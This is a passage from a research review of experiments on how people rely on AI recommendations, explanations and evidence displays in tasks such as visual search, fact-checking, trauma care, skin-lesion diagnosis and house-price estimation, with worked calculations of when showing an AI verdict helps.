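The experiments give mixed support for the idea that people check less as an AI improves. Master workers found 66% of the Ts that the AI missed when it was 70% accurate, and 52% when it was 90% accurate. They were also significantly worse at catching false alarms when the AI was right 95% of the time than when it was right half the time. But the AI's accuracy had no significant effect on how many missed Ts the other workers in the fourth experiment found.

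Even the master workers left fewer AI errors uncorrected when the AI was more accurate, although they caught a smaller share of its errors. The 70% accurate AI missed 12 Ts per person, and the workers failed to find about four of those. The 90% accurate AI missed four, and they failed to find about two.

The mix of errors also mattered. In the third experiment, when the AI was 90% accurate and two thirds of its errors were false alarms, people caught 89% of the false alarms and 44% of the misses. When only a third of the errors were false alarms, they caught 50% of the false alarms and 26% of the misses. The difference was statistically significant only for false alarms, but it fits Matzen and colleagues' explanation that obvious mistakes keep people alert. An AI that makes only subtle mistakes may therefore be harder to supervise than one that makes the same number of mistakes, some of them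 obvious.

Instructions helped when they changed where people looked. In the fourth experiment, some participants read that the most important thing was to classify images *without* a T correctly. With the 70% accurate AI, they found 51% of the Ts that the AI missed, compared with 28% for people who read that all images mattered equally. They seem to have searched the images without boxes more carefully. In the fifth experiment, people who were warned directly that the AI might miss targets found only 30% of the missed Ts.

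The largest differences in the table are between the two groups of workers. With the 70% accurate AI, master workers caught 94% of false alarms and the others caught 41%, on the same images. Checking a single letter takes little skill, so effort probably explains most of this difference. Skill probably matters more in radiology, where beginners may be unable to tell that a suggestion is wrong.

Each of these aids either drew a box or left the image blank, so they all had the same degree of automation, and none of these differences came from how much the AI did.

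### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Accuracy scores usually count "I don't know" and a confident mistake as equally wrong. But a doctor who is confidently wrong may skip the extra test that a doctor who admits to not knowing could order.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and participants could always decline to answer. Some participants could also ask an AI. The researchers chose a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got these questions wrong almost every time.

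In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When participants were not paid for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, although the group with AI gave fewer correct answers (10% compared with 28%).

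The last three experiments added money for some participants, who gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. When people could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it less, for example on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment. In the fourth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically:

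| Group | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| No AI, payment | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI, no payment | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| AI, payment | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Payment doubled the share of correct answers among people with AI and made them somewhat more willing to decline, but they still behaved very differently from people without AI. By these figures, people with AI lost an average of about 39 cents over the six questions, and people without it lost about 4. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of payment on willingness to decline, but they did not detect this in any of the three experiments.

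The researchers argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was almost always wrong. But whether delegating was sensible depends on what people had reason to expect. When the researchers tested three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to those models had good reason to expect a correct answer.

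But some participants must also have given up answers that they would otherwise have got right, because the share of correct answers across the experiments without payment was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Nobody has tested whether people give up "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually correct. If they do, many of their extra answers will be right, and the loss will be limited to questions where they don't know the answer and the AI is wrong.

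### From a bare answer to a finished draft

The routine-failure trade-off predicts that wrong advice does more damage as the AI does more of the work. None of the diagnosis experiments above tested this by comparing a bare answer with a complete draft containing the same error, and their tasks, scoring and error rates differed too much for a meaningful comparison between experiments. In the mammography experiment, the AI suggested only a category, and the gap between right and wrong advice was 37 to 60 points. In the chest X-ray experiment, the advice was closer to a finished report, with a diagnosis and a list of findings, and when the diagnosis was wrong, the findings were written to support it. The gap there was about 40 points.

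Two results provide indirect evidence on the prediction. When Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the AI's answer automatically, people without payment were correct 7% of the time, compared with 11% in the previous experiment, where they had to ask for it. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and comes from separate groups of participants. In the older experiment, Manzey and colleagues detected no effect of the degree of automation on how many students followed a false diagnosis.

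AI-drafted radiology reports would make a stronger test. A label such as "pneumonia" is a single claim that the radiologist can compare with the image. A draft also describes the heart, the bones and the rest of the lungs, and it can be wrong by leaving something out. A radiologist editing a draft that doesn't mention a small fracture is in much the same position as someone looking at an image with no box around the T, so drafts probably make omissions the hardest errors to catch. But a detailed draft also gives the radiologist more to check. If it describes a shadow in the left lung and the left lung is clear, the mistake may be easier to see than with the label alone.

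*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compares formats for the explanation that accompanies a language model's diagnosis in radiology. A radiologist who reads a longer explanation still has to write the report, so a direct test of how drafts affect errors would compare a label with a complete draft containing the same mistake. It would also need to count separately the false statements that radiologists left in and the real findings that they failed to add, since a draft could make one of these errors rarer and the other more common.

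## Showing information without a recommendation

The older experiments compared a group that saw a recommendation with a group that saw only information, both when the aid was right and when it was wrong. Few experiments on machine-learning advice use this design. The closest are about fact-checking, because an AI can search the web and show what it finds without giving a verdict on the claim.

### Ten groups of fact-checkers

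Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people recruited online to judge whether single sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users were accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had already judged each sentence, and the researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, treated the majority view as the correct answer.

The aid was a language model trained to fact-check a sentence in steps. It splits the sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out exact quotations, explains how they relate to each claim, and gives a verdict. Each step produces its own text, so the researchers could show the text from some steps and hide the text from others.

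Working alone, the AI judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and individual people judged 75.1% correctly. It is hard for people to improve on an AI that is so much more accurate than they are, so the researchers looked for sentences where the AI was unsure. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict. That share was 62% or less for 280 sentences, and the main results are for these. The AI judged only 60.5% of them correctly, while the majority vote of several unaided people was correct for 71.3%.

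Jain and colleagues compared ten groups, with each person in only one. The first worked without the AI. The second saw the AI's search results, and the third saw the search results and the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Six more groups saw different combinations of the evidence and reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score. The last saw two outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Everyone could search the web themselves.

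| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure follows from the others in its row. If people were right 86% of the time on the 60.5% of sentences that the AI got right, and 69.8% of the time overall, they must have been right about 45% of the time on the rest.

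Search results with evidence were the only aid that made people significantly more accurate overall than working alone. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The fuller output helped more when the AI was right, but left people about 16 points worse off than no help when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder found the same pattern with pilots, but here the researchers did not have to plant any errors. The comparison with the unaided group is fair because that group worked on the same sentences.

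The overall difference between showing evidence (73.3%) and showing the fuller output (69.8%) was not statistically significant. There is stronger support for the claim that the two aids lead to different kinds of error than for the claim that one is better on average.

It is also uncertain whether the verdict caused the harm, because the fuller output added both a verdict and reasoning. When the AI was wrong, people who saw reasoning without a verdict, or a verdict alone, did not do significantly worse than unaided people. Those who saw a verdict together with reasoning or a confidence score did significantly worse.

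Search results alone raised accuracy only to 68.7%, an increase that could be due to chance. The benefit seems to have come from the AI picking out the relevant passages. Selecting passages is also automation, at an earlier stage than choosing an answer.

### How reliable the AI must be for a verdict to help more

Jain and colleagues don't calculate when the fuller output would beat the evidence, but their figures allow a rough estimate using the earlier inequality. Compared with evidence, the fuller output gains 86 − 79.3, or 6.7 points, when the AI is right (*g*). It loses 64 − 45, or 19 points, when the AI is wrong (*c*). The two are equal when the AI's reliability is

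*r* = *c* / (*g* + *c*) = 19 / (6.7 + 19) ≈ 74%.

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI's accuracy was well below this, and evidence was ahead by 3.5 points. If people behaved the same way on all 1,918 sentences, where the AI was right 87.7% of the time, the fuller output would instead be ahead by about 3.5 points. Jain and colleagues found that some other versions of the aid beat evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident, which fits the estimate.

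The estimate assumes that people respond to the AI in the same way whether the sentences are easy or hard, and whether its errors are common or rare. The second assumption is doubtful because these groups worked only on sentences where the AI's confidence was 75% or less, so they saw many more errors than they would in ordinary use. With fewer errors, they might check less, which would raise the break-even point. Like the earlier calculations, this one counts all errors equally. It is also sensitive to *g*, a small difference between two groups. If the true gain were 3 points, the break-even point would be 86%, and if it were 10 points, it would be 66%.

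An older experiment produced a similar estimate. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had people judge claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. One group read ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Another read a short explanation from ChatGPT that included a verdict. On claims ChatGPT judged correctly, people's accuracy was 61% without help, 79% with the paragraphs and 87% with the explanation. On claims it judged incorrectly, accuracy was 49%, 54% and 35%. Compared with the paragraphs, the explanation therefore raised accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when ChatGPT was wrong, so the two would be equally useful if ChatGPT were right about 70% of the time. Each group had only 16 people, so the closeness of the two estimates may be partly luck.

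A third option is to let the AI decide alone. By the same arithmetic, people with evidence in the experiment by Jain and colleagues are the most accurate option if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time, and the AI alone is the most accurate if it is right more than about 76% of the time. With the figures from Si and colleagues, the two limits are about 70% and 73%. Showing people a verdict is the most accurate choice only between these limits. An AI accurate enough for its verdict to be worth showing is nearly accurate enough to do better without the person, who will reject some of its correct verdicts. This applies to online workers checking facts, and only if accuracy is all that matters. It may not hold for doctors, who often know things about a patient that the AI doesn't.

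Jain and colleagues tested a division of this kind. They let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to people, who were shown evidence. Accuracy on the full set was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people had no aid. They chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so accuracy may be lower on new ones. They also allowed people who had taken part before to join the round with evidence, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

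### Practice, pay and time

In a later round, Jain and colleagues again compared evidence, two fuller versions and no AI. By then, many participants had done similar fact-checking before. Without help, participants judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, slightly more than the earlier group had managed with evidence. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference. The fullest version, which included the confidence score, significantly lowered accuracy, to 70.0%. The version without the score had no significant effect.

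This suggests that an aid can stop being useful, or become harmful, as the people using it improve. But the round was not a controlled test of practice, because the same person could take part in more than one condition, and people who were good at the task may have been more likely to return. It also didn't test whether using the aid makes people lose skill, because the researchers didn't compare people trained with and without it.

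Paying for accuracy gave a similar result. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. With the bonus, unaided people did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% compared with 61.4%), and evidence no longer raised overall accuracy significantly. Extra effort thus reduced the need for evidence, but the bonus did not make people any less likely to follow wrong verdicts in the fuller output.

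Information also takes time to read. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people took 2.53 minutes per claim with the Wikipedia paragraphs and 1.01 minutes with ChatGPT's explanation. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 73% and 74%. The older research counted speed as part of routine performance, and by that standard the recommendation was clearly better in ordinary use. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, people were slower with every aid than when working alone, and slowest with plain search results.

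Evidence can help only the people who read it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put two source documents one click away from each claim and recorded whether people opened them. An AI verdict was always on the screen, so the experiment doesn't test information alone. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. In earlier work the paper cites, people clicked on links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Making evidence easy to reach probably encourages people to open it, although these participants had up to five minutes per claim and little else to do.

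Participants who saw only the AI's verdict and a certainty score were more likely to open all the evidence (83%) than those who also got a written explanation (55% or 57%, depending on the type of explanation). Some people apparently relied on the explanation instead of the documents it summarised.

### Clinicians deciding how to treat injured children

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians from six US hospital systems. The clinicians listened to 12 recorded accounts of injured children, based on real cases, and decided which treatments each child needed. The analysis covers two of these treatments, blood transfusion and neurosurgery. Each recording lasted about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had to finish deciding within 30 seconds of its end.

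Each clinician worked through three cases without AI. In three more, a display collected the child's vital signs and injuries as they came up in the recording and marked what was abnormal. In the other six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment after the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong. They excluded one clinician who had technical problems, which left 816 decisions.

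They reported the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a correct decision under two conditions:

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information alone against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Information with recommendations was significantly better than no AI, and information alone was not. The direct comparison between the two, in the last row, doesn't establish that adding recommendations is better, because its interval runs from a slight disadvantage to a doubling of the odds. With only 204 decisions in the information condition, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect of information, or a real difference between the two displays.

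The timing of the recommendations is a bigger problem. Clinicians often chose an answer while the recording was still playing. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with recommendations, they had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared, and in most of the others they had already made up their minds. People in the older experiments had the recommendation while they were deciding, whereas here it mostly served as a second opinion.

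Few clinicians changed their answers because of a recommendation. They switched to the right answer in 15 of the 66 cases where a correct recommendation appeared after a wrong answer, and gave up a correct answer in only two of the 31 cases where a wrong recommendation appeared after it. Mastrianni and colleagues detected no difference in accuracy between decisions with right and wrong recommendations. This is weak evidence that wrong recommendations are harmless, because the clinicians never saw about a third of them.

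The recommendations may not explain most of the improvement. Clinicians settled on some answers while the recording was still playing, before any recommendation appeared. These early answers were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations, compared with 55% with information alone and 56% without AI. Part of the gap arises because the early group excludes answers that clinicians later corrected, but including those first answers lowers the 64% only to about 62%. The rest may be due to chance, or to clinicians listening more carefully when they knew a recommendation was coming.

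Recommendations that arrive late may still be worth having. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared recommendations with continuous support, in which a system helps pilots follow a developing situation without telling them what to do. Pilots with continuous support thought more about matters beyond the system's limits, and they decided faster when they also received recommendations. In the trauma experiment, neither display detectably changed how long decisions took. Clinicians also disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen reported taking them into account, and 12 ignored them.

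### Similar images of skin lesions

Retrieving similar past cases is another way to inform people without giving an answer. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared this with displaying probabilities. The 302 participants, mostly dermatologists or dermatologists in training, chose among seven diagnoses for each image of a skin lesion, first alone and then with one type of help. The same neural network produced both aids, so neither had the advantage of a better model.

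One aid showed the network's probability for each diagnosis. This works as a recommendation, even though it isn't worded as one, because the most probable diagnosis stands out. When participants changed their answer, they almost always changed it to that diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. The other aid showed images of past lesions with known diagnoses and did not improve accuracy. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds on a case with the similar images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities. They enlarged few of the images, and fewer as they went on.

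The result fits the routine half of the trade-off, but it is as much evidence about the layout as about information in general. The display showed the four closest matches for each of the seven diagnoses, however unlikely the diagnosis. Participants had to compare the lesion with up to 28 images, and the arrangement didn't indicate where to start. If the display had shown only the closest matches overall, a row of mostly melanomas would have hinted at the network's answer. That display would probably have been quicker to use but more misleading when the network was wrong.

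A third aid shows that an aid can give an answer and still not help. It gave the network's estimate of the probability that the lesion was malignant, which didn't help participants choose among seven diagnoses either. The estimate might have helped them decide whether to take a biopsy, but their task was to choose a diagnosis.

Tschandl and colleagues then tested a faulty AI with 155 participants. For images that the network had classified correctly, they moved the highest probability to a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis. The median participant had gained 9.5 percentage points from the aid with the normal probabilities, but lost 6.3 with the faulty ones. Participants at every level of experience were vulnerable. The researchers used only the probabilities in this test, so it doesn't show whether similar images would have protected participants.

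### When the information itself is wrong

The fact-checking experiments counted the AI as wrong when its verdict was wrong, even if people never saw the verdict and the evidence they did see was good. Jain and colleagues' system automatically checked that each quotation matched the text in its search results, but an AI can draw the wrong conclusion from accurate quotations. The researchers mention this as a possible reason why evidence did no harm. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten retrieved paragraphs contained all the sentences needed to judge a claim 81.5% of the time, and when the evidence fell short, it was usually because information was missing. The display in the trauma experiment accurately reported what was mentioned in the recording.

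The status display in Sarter and Schroeder's study sometimes gave pilots false information, and they then did worse than with no display. The modern results show that people can often reach a better answer than the AI from the material it has gathered, provided the material is sound. They are therefore consistent with the older finding that false information does harm.

Real systems can't guarantee that the information they show is accurate and complete. A retrieved page may be false or out of date, and a selection of accurate facts can still mislead if it leaves out the important one. People may also be less suspicious of information than of advice. Warren and colleagues left out the names of their sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. The clinicians in the trauma experiment worried about biased recommendations, but few had similar concerns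 about the information display, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective". Another resident pointed out that the display could emphasise the wrong finding or play down something that nobody had reported yet.

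## Showing explanations or evidence while hiding the AI's answer

The display in the trauma experiment listed the same injuries and vital signs whatever treatment the child needed. A machine-learning system can also explain its prediction, for example by listing the words or symptoms that influenced it most, and designers can show people this explanation while hiding the prediction. Explanation-only aiding resembles the older information displays because neither names an answer. But the explanation gives reasons for one particular answer, and a reader may be able to infer that answer from them, which would make the aid closer to a recommendation than it looks.

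### How reasons can reveal a hidden prediction

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe the problem mathematically. Most popular explanation methods score each feature of a case by how much it supports one chosen answer. Features that count against the answer get low scores, so a display of the top-scoring features leaves them out. In their example, a hospital note records that a patient "denies chest pain". The patient has a 55% chance of being readmitted based on the full note, but the chance may appear to be 80% if the display omits "denies". They prove that explanations of a model's predicted answer can also make that answer look more likely than it is.

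A worked example needs a way to measure how strongly a finding supports an answer. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, use an older statistical measure, the weight of evidence. For a finding *x* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)].

The top of the fraction is how likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true, and the bottom is how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of the hypothesis after the finding equal the log odds before it plus the weight. If a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, a fever doubles the odds of flu, which is a weight of 1 in base-2 logarithms. The weights of several findings can be added together if the findings are independent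 of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

Suppose, in an invented case, that a patient has either flu or a cold, and that a model uses four findings:

| Finding | Weight for flu | Weight for a cold |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | +2 | −2 |
| Muscle aches | +1 | −1 |
| Sneezing | −2 | +2 |
| Gradual onset | −1 | +1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 |

The findings cancel out, so the model predicts flu only because flu is more common that week. The odds of flu are 3 to 2, or a probability of 60%.

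An explanation-only display that showed just the findings supporting the hidden prediction would list fever and muscle aches, and a doctor would easily guess that the model had predicted flu. A doctor who thought these were the only findings would also be too confident, because together they multiply the odds of flu by eight, to 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%. The full table also shows the two findings that point to a cold, so it doesn't reveal the prediction, and it makes clear that the findings don't settle the diagnosis.

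The totals balance here because the example was built that way. In most real cases one column will have a higher total, and anyone who adds up the columns can find the answer the evidence favours. A full table therefore makes the model's answer less prominent but doesn't hide it. The table also leaves out how common each illness is, which the doctor has to know or look up. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues deliberately separate this base rate from the evidence because people often neglect base rates, but some of the ten machine-learning practitioners they interviewed struggled with the idea of prior probability.

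### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, ran an early test of how much accuracy people lose when the AI's answer is hidden. They asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other paid workers had written the fake ones. A simple model classified 87% of the reviews correctly. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

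In Lai and Tan's study, people judging whether reviews were genuine or fake were right 51.1% of the time without help, no better than guessing. Highlighting the ten words that mattered most to the model improved their accuracy slightly. Lai and Tan highlighted them all in one colour so that people could not see whether a word pointed to a genuine review or a fake. Showing the model's label raised accuracy to 61.9%, and adding that the model was about 87% accurate raised it to 74.6%. Even when people were falsely told that the model was only 50% accurate, they did better than with the label alone, because any mention of accuracy made them follow the model more.

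These differences mostly reflect how often people followed a model that was far better at the task than they were. Someone who copied every label would have scored 87%. People working alone were guessing, so wrong labels seldom replaced a sound judgment. The experiment shows the benefit of revealing the answer when the model is much better than the person, but it provides little evidence of the harm when the model is wrong.

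A later experiment, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), gave people a short tutorial and then tested highlights in two colours, green for words associated with genuine reviews and red for words associated with fakes. According to Kornowicz's summary in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), explanations alone improved performance, and adding the model's recommendation brought no further benefit. This may be because the colours had already revealed the answer, since a person who sees eight red words and two green ones can probably guess what the model recommends.

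People can also know whether a word suggests a fake without understanding why. In interviews for the same project, all 12 participants who had studied selected examples were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake. Seven relied on memorising words or matching patterns. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

### What people learn from an explanation

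Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn from the help they get. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each nutrition fact, such as that avocados are high in fat, was needed to answer three questions. Participants answered the first without help, the second with or without help, and the third without help.

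The researchers measured gains from the first question to the later ones as a share of the improvement that was possible. A person who went from 50% to 75% correct had made half the possible improvement and scored 0.5. (When people got worse, the researchers divided the drop by the starting score instead.)

In each experiment, the same people used AI help for some facts and worked without it for others. For some of the unaided facts, they learned only whether their answer was right. For the rest, they also got an explanation after answering. The three experiments differed in the AI help:

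| AI help | People | Gain with help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards, right-or-wrong feedback only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's decisions while they had it. But only the explanation without a recommendation led to significantly better decisions afterwards than simple feedback did, and Gajos and Mamykina replicated this result. People who answered alone and then read an explanation learned about as much (0.32 in the third experiment).

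On the last question, people had to manage without the aid, as in the older research on automation breakdowns but on a smaller scale. They did not do detectably worse after recommendations than after simple feedback. They missed a chance to learn, which is less serious than losing a skill they already had. The first experiment took a median of six minutes, so these results can't show what happens after months of use.

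The explanations nearly gave away the answers. If the question is which meal has more fat, and people are shown that avocados are a significant source of fat, they only have to spot the avocado. That small step may have been enough to make people think about the fact and remember it, so an explanation that gives away the answer can still teach people something. But the immediate benefit of such revealing explanations is not evidence that people decide well without being told the answer.

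The simulated AI was also never wrong, so the experiments cover only the routine half of the trade-off. They don't test whether an explanation for a wrong answer might mislead people as much as the answer itself. Two smaller doubts are that Gajos and Mamykina never compared explanation-only help with a recommendation in the same experiment, and that the third display had arrows pointing to the explanation, while the other two had arrows pointing to the answer. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking also learned more from the explanation alone (0.39) than people who enjoyed it less (0.26).

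### Evidence for every option

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that hiding the answer doesn't go far enough. Miller compares a friend called Bluster, who always gives an answer and defends it, with one called Prudence, who asks what you are considering and tells you what speaks for and against it. On this view, an aid that shows only an explanation is still like Bluster, even though it withholds its answer, because it offers no help with any option except the one the machine favours.

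Miller's alternative is hypothesis-driven aiding, also called evaluative AI. In a sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the system narrows seven possible diagnoses to the three most plausible. The doctor picks one, sees the evidence for and against it, such as the lesion's colour or shape, and can then do the same for the other two.

The argument draws on research showing that experts often start with a hunch and then test it. Miller cites Rudolph's (2003) study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that only provides support for a single answer does little to help with that search.

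Miller acknowledges several drawbacks of the proposal. Going through evidence takes effort, and people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. Miller recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions where people have time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions made at scale. This would probably rule out using the approach for most moderation of individual posts. Narrowing seven diagnoses to three is also a partial recommendation, and it will mislead the doctor if the correct diagnosis is among the four the system plays down.

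Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people recruited online. Participants saw six features of a house, such as its age and location, and judged whether its price was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the weights of evidence for it. A second group saw the same weights, but not the prediction or the price category they referred to. A third group saw the weights for all three categories but no prediction. The researchers chose 12 houses, six that the model got right and six that it got wrong.

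| Measure | Recommendation with evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Overreliance: chose the model's answer when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance: rejected the model's answer when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence by averaging the squared gap between how likely people said their answer was to be right and whether it was (1 if right, 0 if wrong). People with evidence for every price scored significantly better than either of the other groups. But all three groups' averages were worse than 0.25, the score someone would get by always giving their chosen answer a 50% likelihood.

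When the model was right, agreeing with it meant being right, so the underreliance figures also show how accurate people were on those houses. They answered correctly 82% of the time with the recommendation, 59% with evidence for the hidden prediction and 76% with evidence for every price.

The group that saw evidence for the hidden prediction chose the model's answer almost as often when it was wrong (54%) as when it was right (59%), so they seem to have made little use of the evidence. In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices, and those in this condition mostly reported using the features of the house. They couldn't easily interpret evidence without knowing which price it supported. An explanation-only aid therefore works much like a recommendation if people can tell which answer the reasons support, but they may ignore it if they can't. The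 nutrition experiments avoided the second problem by using a simple fact that people could easily connect to the question.

The full table let people connect the evidence to an answer without singling one out. They agreed with the model 76% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a much wider gap than with the recommendation (82% and 74%). In the fact-checking results, too, people stayed more independent when they saw selected evidence than when they saw a verdict. However, no group worked without the model, so the 53% does not measure how often the table misled people. In the two groups that never saw a prediction, "overreliance" means only that the person and the model gave the same wrong answer.

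The results also depend on the model being wrong half the time. Compared with the full table, the recommendation made people 6.6 points more accurate when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the share of answers matching the wrong prediction was 20.6 points higher with the recommendation. If everyone who avoided the wrong prediction found the right price, the recommendation would lead to more correct answers overall if the model was right more than about 76% of the time. If only half of them did in each group, the threshold would be about 61%. These estimates assume that people would behave the same way with a more reliable model.

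The table could also mislead people as effectively as a recommendation. For one house, the evidence supported a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. All the participants who saw the full table chose medium, but the actual price was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. Showing evidence for all three options doesn't help when that evidence is misleading.

### Later tests, and the shortage of clinicians

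Kornowicz ran a preregistered experiment with a control group, which Le and colleagues' study lacked. The 375 participants, recruited online in Germany, estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each person, such as age, education and number of children, and could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. A simple model supplied recommendations or evidence for and against a high income. In the evaluative AI group, participants had to press buttons to see the evidence.

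| Group | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41.3 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41.2 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56.4 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 51.7 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI made people's judgments worse, even though its average score was poor. The groups that got evidence were significantly slower than both the unaided group and the group that got only a recommendation. Le and colleagues had found no difference in time, probably because all their groups had evidence to read.

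Of the 91 people who could ask for evidence, 63% opened both sides for every case. The others left at least some of it unread, even though they had only four decisions to make and money at stake. When people described how they had decided, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the person, and those in the evaluative AI group mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suggests that people in all the AI groups let the AI do some of their thinking, whether or not they saw a recommendation. But people may have written about the AI instead of the facts, so the counts are only a rough measure of what they considered.

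Any aid had little room to improve people's estimates, because the model scored 0.178, only slightly better than unaided people. Its predictions were right for 15 of the 20 people in the sample. Each participant also made just four estimates, so the averages are noisy. Kornowicz reports that Carton and colleagues (2020), using an AI that performed worse than people, found no benefit from explanations, recommendations or both together. In the hotel experiment, where labels produced large gains, the model was 36 points more accurate than the people it advised.

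Miller proposed hypothesis-driven aiding partly for doctors, but the tests above used lay people. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a working version of the skin-lesion tool. A user uploads an image and picks one of seven diagnoses, and the tool marks visual features that support it or count against it. On 140 test images, the underlying models were about as accurate as standard image classifiers, but Le and colleagues left an evaluation by experts to later work. In one version, the features are labelled only with numbers and example images, not medical names, so a doctor would first have to work out what each one means.

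*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) applies the framework in a longitudinal clinical case study. Such a study can show how clinicians work with a tool over time, but not whether they would have made better decisions if the tool had given them a recommendation.

The closest experiment with clinicians is the trauma study by Mastrianni and colleagues, in which the information shown was not sorted into evidence for and against each treatment. Its results give no particular reason to expect that experienced clinicians do better without recommendations. In borderline cases, where help should matter most, information with recommendations more than doubled the odds of a correct decision compared with no AI (odds ratio 2.23, 95% confidence interval 1.29 to 3.87), while information alone had no detectable effect. However, many of the recommendations arrived after the clinicians had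 decided.

### Whether recommendations create a "hidden bias"

Benk and Miller argue that even if accuracy is the same with and without recommendations, the choice between them matters because recommendations change how much evidence people require. Their 290 participants each did ten practice puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without it. In each puzzle, they judged whether a theme connected some of the words in a set of 16. GPT-4 had generated the AI's answers in advance, and 70% of them were right. The five groups had no AI, a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with a tool for exploring alternatives, or the exploration tool alone.

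The researchers detected no difference in Brier score. People averaged 48.5 seconds per decision with the exploration tool alone and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

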